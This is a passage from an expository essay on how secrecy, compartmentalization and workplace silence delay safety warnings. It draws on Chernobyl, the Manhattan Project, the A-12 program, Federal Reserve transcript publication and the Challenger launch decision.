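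Covering more of the separately held facts helped more than giving them a larger share of the conversation. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found something similar when three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of separately held information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Discussing common knowledge presumably hurt only by leaving less time for the rest.

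These experiments mostly used student groups with little at stake, and the experimenters had arranged the facts to mislead them. Engineers in a real program usually know who the specialists are and can ask them. But the student groups had all the necessary facts in the room and were free to mention them, whereas in a compartmentalized program the right people may never meet, or may break the law by answering each other's questions. Advisers at the top can face the same barriers, as some did when the government debated the hydrogen bomb. If groups pool their knowledge this badly without any barriers, removing the barriers is not enough. Somebody also has to ask each person what they know that the others do not.

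### The reactor that could speed up when told to stop

The Soviet RBMK, the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, had two weaknesses that made each other worse. Water boiled as it ran up through the core. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so when more of it turned to steam, the power could rise and make still more steam. Operators controlled the power with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they could insert them all at once.

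The other weakness was in the rods. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when such a rod was fully out of the core, a column of water sat beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly strengthen the reaction there before the absorber arrived. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully.

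People in the Soviet nuclear industry knew about both weaknesses before 1986. The United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first accepted a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised that judgment and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, which had traced who knew what and when.

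The first clear sign that the RBMK design was dangerous came in November 1975, when an accident at the first of these reactors, near Leningrad, damaged it and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. By the following May, a commission of the ministry responsible for the design understood that the reactor's own characteristics were to blame, and recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants the real causes, and no faster system was in place by 1986.

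After Leningrad, the plants received a rule that operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core and shut the reactor down if the number fell lower. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl and later went to prison for it, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The documents contained no warning that with too few rods in, the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. Dyatlov had obvious reasons to say this, but the Shteynberg commission found the same thing in the operating procedures.

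Then, in late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors measured the rod effect directly at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth unit, the one that later exploded. The institute that supervised the science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In 1984 the chief designer wrote to all the RBMK plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. But he never imposed the limit, the operating procedures stayed the same, and the staff received no explanation. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

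In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. During the test, they let the number of rods in the core fall below 15. Later calculations put it at the equivalent of about eight. The computer that worked out the figure was some 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation, and had become unreliable during the test. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within about three seconds the instruments signaled a runaway rise in power. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor, though it says the exact cause may never be certain.

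This was close to what the colonel at Oak Ridge had proposed, which was to give people the rule without the reason for it. Operators who thought the 15-rod limit was there to keep power evenly spread could treat a lower figure as a nuisance to tolerate during a test. The Shteynberg commission believed that they might have acted differently had they known what the limit protected. That is plausible but impossible to prove, and the IAEA still judged some of their actions very harshly. When they could not reach the planned power level, they changed the test on the spot and carried on in conditions that nobody had analyzed.

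It is harder to tell how much of this was secrecy and how much was bad management. The IAEA mostly blames poor communication between the designers and the plants, and a regulator too weak to insist on anything. Chornobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, says that the designers knew of the reactor's shortcomings and did not inform the staff. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a post on a personal blog, counts at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before 1986, and says that officials treated them as state secrets and kept them even from the industry's own managers and operators. The post is weak evidence by itself. But the ministry that designed the RBMK also built the country's nuclear weapons, and the misleading official cause given for the Leningrad accident is hard to explain by poor communication alone.

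Even after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet experts left the control rod flaw out of their presentation to the IAEA in August 1986. Some analysts abroad could not reproduce the recorded power surge from the data they had been given, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect the following year. Outsiders with only part of the data had identified the flaw in about a year, although no one had explained it to the operators in the more than two years it was known before the explosion.

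### Why Groves divided the work anyway

Groves defended his rule with the usual argument about spies and careless talkers, and he also argued that it made work more efficient. People who did not know about their neighbors' problems would get on with their own or, as he put it, stick to their knitting.

The second argument fits badly with another of Feynman's stories. The Army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculations on IBM punched-card machines, without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine problems in three months. They also invented a way to correct an error partway through a calculation without starting again. Knowing the purpose doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Feynman had just replaced a supervisor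 who had lost interest, and the group had begun to run several problems at once. Still, people who know what a number means can more easily notice when it looks wrong, which matters for safety as well as speed.

The argument about spies is much stronger. The Soviet Union had several sources inside the project, and how much each could give away depended a good deal on his job. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, could offer little more than rough sketches of the parts he worked on. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whose job was to calculate how the plutonium bomb would implode, handed over a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of that bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the science and the scientists, lists security breaches in the project among the factors in the postwar nuclear rivalry.

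But Groves's rule could not have stopped Fuchs, because his own work required most of the information he gave away. Better vetting might have stopped him, since British security had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist. Compartmentalization limited what minor spies could give away, but did much less to limit a spy whose job put him at the center of the program.

Los Alamos was a partial exception to the rule. Oppenheimer argued that the scientists could not design a bomb without knowing about one another's problems, and Groves reluctantly accepted a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about work across the laboratory. In exchange, contact with the outside world was more tightly controlled. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa behind fences, and censors read the mail. Information was also withheld from some people inside the fence, including the soldiers who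 ran the IBM machines.

According to *The atomic bomb*, Segrè's group reported in April 1944 that plutonium made in reactors contained a significant amount of another isotope, plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons by itself, and these would have set off the chain reaction too early in the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos was then designing, which was to fire one piece of metal into another like a shell from a gun. The laboratory gave up that design within a few months and turned to implosion. Someone who did not know how fast the gun could bring the pieces together would have seen the measurement as a minor fact about an isotope, but Segrè knew the speed and had been checking for this kind of trouble. He also recognized the danger in the green water at Oak Ridge because he knew what the uranium was for.

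## Why people who see a danger stay silent

When Segrè saw the green water at Oak Ridge, he asked about it on the spot. He risked little by asking, because he was a visiting expert whom nobody at the plant could fire, and Oppenheimer would take him seriously. A plant employee with the same worry would have had more to lose and less chance of being heard, and might well have said nothing.

### When speaking up seems worth it

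One simple way to describe the choice is as a comparison. A person speaks up when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the people in charge will heed the warning, *B* is the benefit if they do, as the speaker values it, and *C* is the expected cost to the speaker. *B* already allows for the chance that the speaker is wrong. The speaker pays *C* whether or not anyone listens.

Suppose an engineer thinks a test is dangerous and would pay $200,000 of her own money to have her company postpone it. She thinks she has a 20 percent chance of persuading her managers, so speaking up is worth $40,000 to her. She also sees a 10 percent chance of losing her job for it, which would cost her $150,000 before she found another as good, and she would pay $5,000 to avoid the unpleasantness. She speaks up because the expected cost, $20,000, is less than the $40,000 that speaking up is worth to her.

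In a secret program, she cannot show the problem to an outside expert or see another team's results, so her chance of persuading anyone falls to 10 percent. If speaking up goes badly, she may lose her clearance and therefore every job in her field, which would cost her $600,000. Even if that risk is still only 10 percent, her expected cost is now $65,000 against a benefit of $20,000, so she stays silent.

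Two of her colleagues may have the same worry. If speaking together would give the three of them a 40 percent chance of a hearing, each would gain $80,000 by joining in, and all three would speak. But they first have to find one another, and in a compartmentalized program, just asking a colleague about the worry may break a rule.

| | Ordinary company | Secret program, alone | Secret program, with two allies |
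|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being heeded | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | $40,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected personal cost | $20,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Does she speak? | Yes | No | Yes |

An engineer in a secret program risks prosecution if she takes a safety problem outside it. At an ordinary company, she could usually go to a regulator, a union or a newspaper, though she might lose her job. The Espionage Act, the main American law against disclosing defense secrets, makes no exception for good motives. This matters even to someone who would never go to a newspaper, because managers have less reason to listen to a person who can't take the problem elsewhere.

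The figures are invented, and people seldom make such calculations. Some would speak up whatever the odds. But the comparison separates two reasons for silence, the belief that nobody will listen and the fear of suffering for it. Legal protection for dissenters reduces the fear but may not change the belief that nobody will listen.

### Silence in workplaces without secrets

In a 2000 article, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave the name "organizational silence" to employees' widespread withholding of concerns. In their account, employees come to believe that speaking up about problems is not worth the effort (a low *p*) and that it is dangerous (a high *C*). Morrison and Milliken traced both beliefs to managers who fear criticism and assume that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions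 to themselves and create few ways for staff to report problems. Employees then compare notes, and the two beliefs spread among them.

The article was purely theoretical, but three years later Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom recalled at least once keeping an important concern from their boss. They mentioned the fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers more often than they mentioned outright punishment. Forty interviews cannot show how common silence is, but they suggest that mild penalties are enough to cause it.

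People hesitate to deliver bad news even when it is not their fault and the listener has no power over them. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students relay a message asking another student to call home about either good or bad news. The students passed on the full message more readily when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found in 1987 that students took longer to tell someone they had failed a test than that they had passed, but only when the other person could see them. Messengers therefore seem to hesitate partly because they worry about how they will look. In a program with several layers of management, people at each layer have to overcome this reluctance again.

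James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the unspoken rules that people follow. They drew on interviews with nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, followed by surveys elsewhere, and described five such rules in 2011:

- Don't criticize something your boss may have helped create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
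- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who believed these rules more strongly also reported staying silent more often. Detert and Edmondson argue that employees learn the rules early and apply them even to bosses who would welcome criticism. The rule about solid data is particularly damaging in compartmentalized programs, because the worried person may not have access to the missing data.

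The fear is partly realistic. Ethan Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of it, and were less likely to adopt the challengers' ideas. Employees may also stay quiet because they assume somebody else will mention the problem. Insiya Hussain and colleagues showed in 2019 that people speak up less when they think their coworkers have the same information. Compartmentalization might help with this, since a person who knows that only she has a fact cannot leave it to others to report, but she usually has no way of knowing whether anyone else has it.

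### Psychological safety and its limits

Edmondson is better known for her work on psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that members can speak up or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. That work began in the 1990s with a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they reported more, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A short list of reported problems is therefore hard for anyone overseeing a secret program to interpret, since it may mean that there are few problems or that the staff are afraid to report them.

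In her best-known study, published in 1999, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated how well seven statements described their team, such as that it was safe to take a risk there or that the others would hold a mistake against them. Members of the same team tended to give similar ratings, while ratings differed between teams, so she could treat safety as a property of the team. Other questions asked how often the team sought feedback, discussed its errors and tested its assumptions. Managers and people who used each team's work rated its performance.

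Teams that felt safer did more of this learning, and teams that did more learning performed better. When Edmondson controlled for learning, safety had no clear separate link with performance, which fits the idea that safety helps by getting people to talk about problems. Confidence in the team's abilities did not predict learning once she controlled for safety. But a survey at one company cannot show causation, and members of a successful team may feel safe because things are going well.

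Later studies found the same pattern. Lance Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples in 2017, covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, and found that people shared more information, learned more and performed better where psychological safety was higher. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson found stronger links in work that depends heavily on knowledge, as research on weapons or AI does. Most of these studies also relied on surveys, so even together they do not show whether psychological safety causes these results.

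People who feel safe to speak up also feel safe to propose something bad. In a study published in 2011, Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis gave student teams an opportunity to cheat. Among teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results, those with more psychological safety cheated more. A close team of engineers who believe that their mission justifies almost anything might find it easy to discuss skipping a test. In 2023, Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported that very high psychological safety went with worse performance on routine tasks, a category that includes checking procedures and logging results. The association was weaker in teams that held their members jointly accountable.

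A 2024 study of health care workers by Derrick Bransby, Michaela Kerrissey and Edmondson also found that new arrivals felt more psychologically safe than their longer-serving colleagues, but soon lost that safety and took years to regain it. A program that asks newcomers what looks odd to them should therefore do so soon after they join.

Edmondson and Kerrissey stressed in 2025 that psychological safety does not mean getting one's way. It reduces *C* in the comparison above but need not raise *p*. It also exists mostly within small teams. A tester who trusts her teammates completely may still fear the security office or a senior director she has never met.

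### Secret-keeping as part of who a person is

In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Daniel Ellsberg accepts that fear for their careers is usually enough to keep officials quiet, but he argues that the promise of secrecy also becomes part of their identity. Ellsberg had held more than a dozen clearances as an official and as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of American decisions in Vietnam.

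Officials are given secrets as an honor, after years of proving discreet. They take pride in this trust, which marks them as members of an elite. If they break their promise of secrecy, they show themselves as much as others that the trust was a mistake. For such people, Ellsberg writes, losing all one's clearances "amounts to social death". He faced twelve felony charges and a possible 115 years in prison before a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. For at least 15 years afterward, his former colleagues, nearly all of whom had clearances to protect, would not be seen in a room with him, with two or three exceptions.

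Ellsberg also describes how the habit of secrecy keeps possible allies apart. His friend Anthony Russo, who worked at RAND and had a top-secret clearance, asked him several times whether he knew anyone with access to the Vietnam study. Ellsberg said no, although he had worked on it and had a copy in his office safe. Lying to a friend came easily because it had long been part of the job. Russo later helped him copy the study and stood trial with him.

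The essay is the testimony of one man, Ellsberg, who broke the rules and wrote it to persuade others to do the same. It mostly concerns telling Congress or the press, a much bigger step than telling one's boss. Ellsberg says some officials who opposed the wars in Vietnam and Iraq did voice their doubts inside the government, without effect. His account therefore better explains why those officials didn't go outside the government than why others never voiced doubts at all.

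Ellsberg says that experienced officials break the formal rules quite freely, even with reporters, when this helps their boss or agency. But they reliably guard information that could help a rival, including one within their own department, and a safety problem is often information of this kind. Ellsberg also believed that, at least before the Obama administration, prosecution was much less likely than officials had been led to think. Because people act on the risk they perceive, an exaggerated threat of prosecution can silence them just as a real one can.

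### The A-12, a secret plane that was always on schedule

In the 1980s the Navy wanted a stealth attack plane for its aircraft carriers. In January 1988 it gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract to develop the A-12, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The companies would have to pay for anything above the ceiling. Only people on a special access list could learn the details of the secret program.

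A Pentagon analyst detected a possible cost overrun on the Navy's A-12 around 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*, but the Navy's program manager kept describing the plane as on track. In December 1989 the Navy accepted a major design review although the contractors had not finished the work for it, according to *Naval Aviation* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft programs, and in April 1990 he assured Congress that the A-12 was on schedule and on budget, Time reported. In June the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the contract's price ceiling and could not absorb the loss. Cheney canceled the plane in January 1991.

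The Navy's deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, investigated why bad news about the A-12 had taken so long to arrive. He found that the contractors had seen costs rising and work falling behind but had not told the Navy promptly. He also faulted the program manager for trusting optimistic projections when the contractors' own cost reports showed that the program was doing much worse. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, part of the Pentagon bureaucracy knew of the problems but did not want to challenge its superiors. In one case, somebody put away a report on the problems and forgot it. Beach thought the cause was cultural, since officials felt pressure to give their superiors good news. He saw no reason to think the Navy was unusual and expected such failures to happen again.

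The government already had the warning about the A-12, in figures that the contractors routinely sent in, so nobody needed to leak anything or defy an order. Wayne Abba, who was the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance at the time, calls the revelation only "seemingly sudden" in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026). The failure came at the fourth step in a warning's path, passing it upward, and perhaps also at the fifth, since the Defense Department had ignored its own signs of an overrun that spring, according to Aviation Week's (1990) summary of the investigators' findings.

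The same magazine reported that the Navy and Pentagon inquiries found that the plane's classified status had hindered oversight. Fewer people could see the figures, so fewer could ask about them. The contractors later complained that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth from other secret aircraft. The courts never decided whether this was true, because the evidence was secret. If it was, compartmentalization helped cause the delays as well as hide them. But bad news also stalls in programs that are not secret, as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch found, and defense contractors have run over budget on many unclassified planes.

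Silence later hurt some of the people involved. The Navy removed the program's top officials, and Time reported the dismissal of the admiral whose oversight system had failed to alert the Pentagon. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, resigned in December 1990, two days after the department's inspector general testified to Congress about the A-12. The simple comparison leaves out this risk. A person who expects the truth to emerge within a year has a reason to report it now. In a secret program, the truth may never emerge, or may emerge only after the person who kept quiet has moved to another job.

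### When the Federal Reserve published its debates

Secrecy may help people speak frankly as well as silence them, so opening a closed meeting to the public may not produce more dissent. Joshua Rovner (2020), in *The Blessings of Secrecy*, argues that intelligence advisers are more candid in private, and that leaders accept unwelcome facts more easily when these cannot be used against them in public. He offers little direct evidence on candor, and some of the best evidence comes from a body that has nothing to do with weapons or intelligence.

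The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, consists of up to seven Federal Reserve governors and the 12 presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what the same people said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

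Even in closed meetings, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) voiced disagreement more often than they voted against the chairman. Meade (2005), *The FOMC*, found disagreement over interest rates in about 30 percent of the views members expressed in discussion, but in 7.5 percent of formal votes. The paper notes a similar gap at the Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40 percent of votes in their private conferences and 9 percent of published votes.

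Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew the transcripts would be published. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's data to compare the four years before 1993 with the four years after. Voting members gave about the same number of opinions in each period, but voiced dissents fell from 48 to 27, and dissenting votes from 35 to 13. By several measures the later years were more complicated, so the drop can't obviously be explained by easier interest rate decisions.

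Some of the argument may have moved to private discussions before the meetings. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead members to settle their positions one-on-one beforehand. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, later said that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings and that the governors came to hold their real debate among themselves the day before. The regional presidents did not take part. Voiced dissent fell by 71 percent among governors but only 29 percent among presidents, as one would expect if the governors were arguing elsewhere. Swank and colleagues point out that a pre-meeting like this can produce a worse decision than a fully closed meeting, because the governors may settle the matter without hearing what the presidents know. Nobody knows how much of this went on before 1993.

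Publication also had a good effect. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about. In the debate on setting interest rates, members made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions after 1993, while citing 45 percent more numbers. They read out prepared remarks where they had once argued back and forth. The Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which could explain some of the missing interruptions, and the economy had changed too. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to make.

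In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newcomers responded to publication by bringing more figures and a wider range of topics than the veterans did. In the policy debate that followed, where Greenspan spoke first, they asked fewer questions, kept closer to what others were discussing and became slightly less likely to dissent. Colleagues nevertheless took up more of the newcomers' topics than before. Hansen and colleagues infer from this that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the added conformity.

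Less dissent does not necessarily mean worse decisions. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and again found less disagreement after 1993, especially among governors. But they estimate that publication made members' recommendations correct more often overall, because an improvement in recessions outweighed a decline in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their habitual leanings toward high or low rates. This result is less certain than the fall in dissent because it relies on a statistical model to infer which recommendations were correct.

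Publication does not make open dissent impossible either. In July 2026 three members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted against the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, at his second meeting (Burns, 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*). No new chairman had faced so much opposition so early since Paul Volcker, who had four dissents at his second meeting in 1979. Warsh had earlier helped the Bank of England look for a compromise between openness and private debate. Under the arrangement in place since March 2015, the Bank publishes transcripts of the meeting where its committee decides interest rates eight years later, but protects the previous day's debate as a "safe space", according to the London School of Economics. In the Bank's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response*, Warsh praised members' readiness on that first day to play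 devil's advocate and interrupt one another.

Before 1993 the Fed's committee met in confidence but was not very insulated. Outsiders knew its decisions, had most of the same economic data and criticized it constantly. Governors had terms of up to 14 years, and a member who annoyed the chairman did not lose the right to work as an economist. Publication added the risk of looking foolish to outsiders. The engineer in a secret program is already protected from that risk. She fears the managers who hear her warning and can affect her clearance, and keeping the minutes from the public does not hide her name from them.

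## Schedule pressure and the space shuttle disasters

On the evening of January 27, 1986, the engineers who knew most about the space shuttle's booster rockets told NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because it would be too cold. Their vice president presented the recommendation, but their company reversed it about two hours later. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

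President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the loss of Challenger. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes the participants in the launch decision at length, so outsiders know far more about that decision than about most decisions in secret programs.

### Seals that were not supposed to burn

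Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When the rocket ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and close it. The second ring was a backup.

A 1977 test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure, although the designers had expected them to press together. The rubber therefore had to spring outward fast enough to follow the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable and warned of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol disagreed, and the design stayed.

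By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the booster's backup O-ring might not seal once pressure had built up. NASA's rules did not allow the shuttle to rely on a single seal whose failure could destroy it, so headquarters signed a waiver a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that the waiver was approved so that the shuttle could fly, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

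Hot gas burned an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Such damage was rare until early 1984, when it began to appear in the joints between booster segments on more than half of missions. A safety check probably contributed. Workers tested the rings by blowing air into the joint, and had raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and jets of hot gas came through the holes. Both Thiokol and NASA knew this, but kept the higher pressure to be sure the joints passed the test.

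Managers accepted more damage to the rings as the damage grew. In 1984 they calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 percent. In June 1985, engineers inspected a joint near the nozzle from a flight that April and found that a ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which formally required NASA to deal with the problem before it flew again, but he waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know that the constraint existed.

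Warnings also got shorter as they moved up through management. In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past two of the seals between booster segments. Thiokol noted in its analysis that cold made such leaks more likely, and Mulloy presented an 18-page version at one review in February. Later that month, the top-level review received a single page that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

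Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice president in July 1985 that the company risked losing a flight unless it set up a team to fix the joint. Thiokol set up a team, but in October Robert Ebeling, a manager, began a report on its progress with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, though nobody had solved it. When the commission asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why he wanted the problem closed, he said he had been asked to do it.

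### The teleconference

On January 27 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had measured it in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a launch, the backup ring's chance of sealing began to fall after about a sixth of a second.

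Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a telephone conference with Marshall and the launch site in Florida at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy head of engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

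Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. He later agreed that he might have asked whether they should wait until April. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

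Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the argument again, with photographs and a sketch, until each saw that he was not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and the company came back on the line to recommend launching. Marshall's shuttle project manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

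No safety staff took part because no one had thought to invite any, the Rogers Commission found. At around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy regarded as a problem his own level had already resolved. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, though he said this with the benefit of hindsight.

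### Who had to prove what

In a normal readiness review, a contractor had to show NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night Thiokol's staff were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. He noticed the reversal only several days later.

The change mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. In its final fax to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait.

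Thiokol's engineers could not have met the new standard even with a much better argument. At the hearings, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked Boisjoly whether he had been looking for proof that the seals would fail. Boisjoly said yes, and Feynman pointed out that proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five had held.

Some participants denied that anything unusual had happened. Russell thought the meeting was much like any other readiness review, and Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), with Boisjoly as co-author, quote both men but find Hardy's view hard to reconcile with a launch below 40°F, the temperature at which NASA had certified the boosters. Lund could start following a new rule without anyone announcing it, and his account seems the most believable,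 partly because it is unflattering to him.

### The flights without damage

The participants also handled the temperature data badly. According to the Rogers Commission, managers compared only flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and the damage showed no obvious pattern across that range. Nearly all the flights without damage had been warm, but they seemed irrelevant to the cause of the damage.

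The table below groups Simonoff's (1999) figures for the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. It counts damage to the joints between booster segments, the type of joint whose failure destroyed Challenger.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

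Logistic regression, a standard method for data of this kind, can turn the same figures into a curve. Let *p* be the chance of damage to any one of the six main rings in these joints, and *T* the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The curve that best fits Simonoff's data is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

It gives each ring a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F, 26 percent at 53°F and 82 percent at 31°F, the estimated temperature of Challenger's joints. At 31°F, it predicts damage to about five of the six rings. The exact figure is unreliable because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, and very few of those flights were cold.

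A damaged O-ring can still seal, so in 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley looked beyond damage and estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure. They put the risk from these joints alone at 13 percent or more at 31°F and 2 percent or more at 60°F. Waiting for a mild day would have removed most of the danger, but not all of it.

*Challenger*, Cherry's handout for statistics students, reprints their introduction, which says that a plot of only the damaged flights played an important role that night. This is doubtful because, as Robison and colleagues note, hardly any of the 13 charts Thiokol presented showed temperature alongside damage. The argument was mostly a comparison of two flights, the cold one in January 1985 and the one at 75°F.

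The design expert Edward Tufte has claimed that one good graph of all the flights would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it, because they had asked for the launch temperatures of all earlier flights and had not received them. Boisjoly, a coauthor, was defending his own conduct, but the reply is persuasive. It means the failure was partly one of divided knowledge, even though no secrecy rule kept the facts apart. The engineers' main evidence was also physical, consisting of blackened grease found between the rings and tests on cold rubber. A graph would have given Boisjoly the numbers people asked him for, but managers who wanted proof of failure might still have called it inconclusive.

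### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman, who as a young man had investigated uranium storage at Oak Ridge, also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the odds at around 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

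The record of earlier rockets suggested that the managers were far too optimistic. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Engineers disagreed about the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. Those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300 and those at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, while an outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

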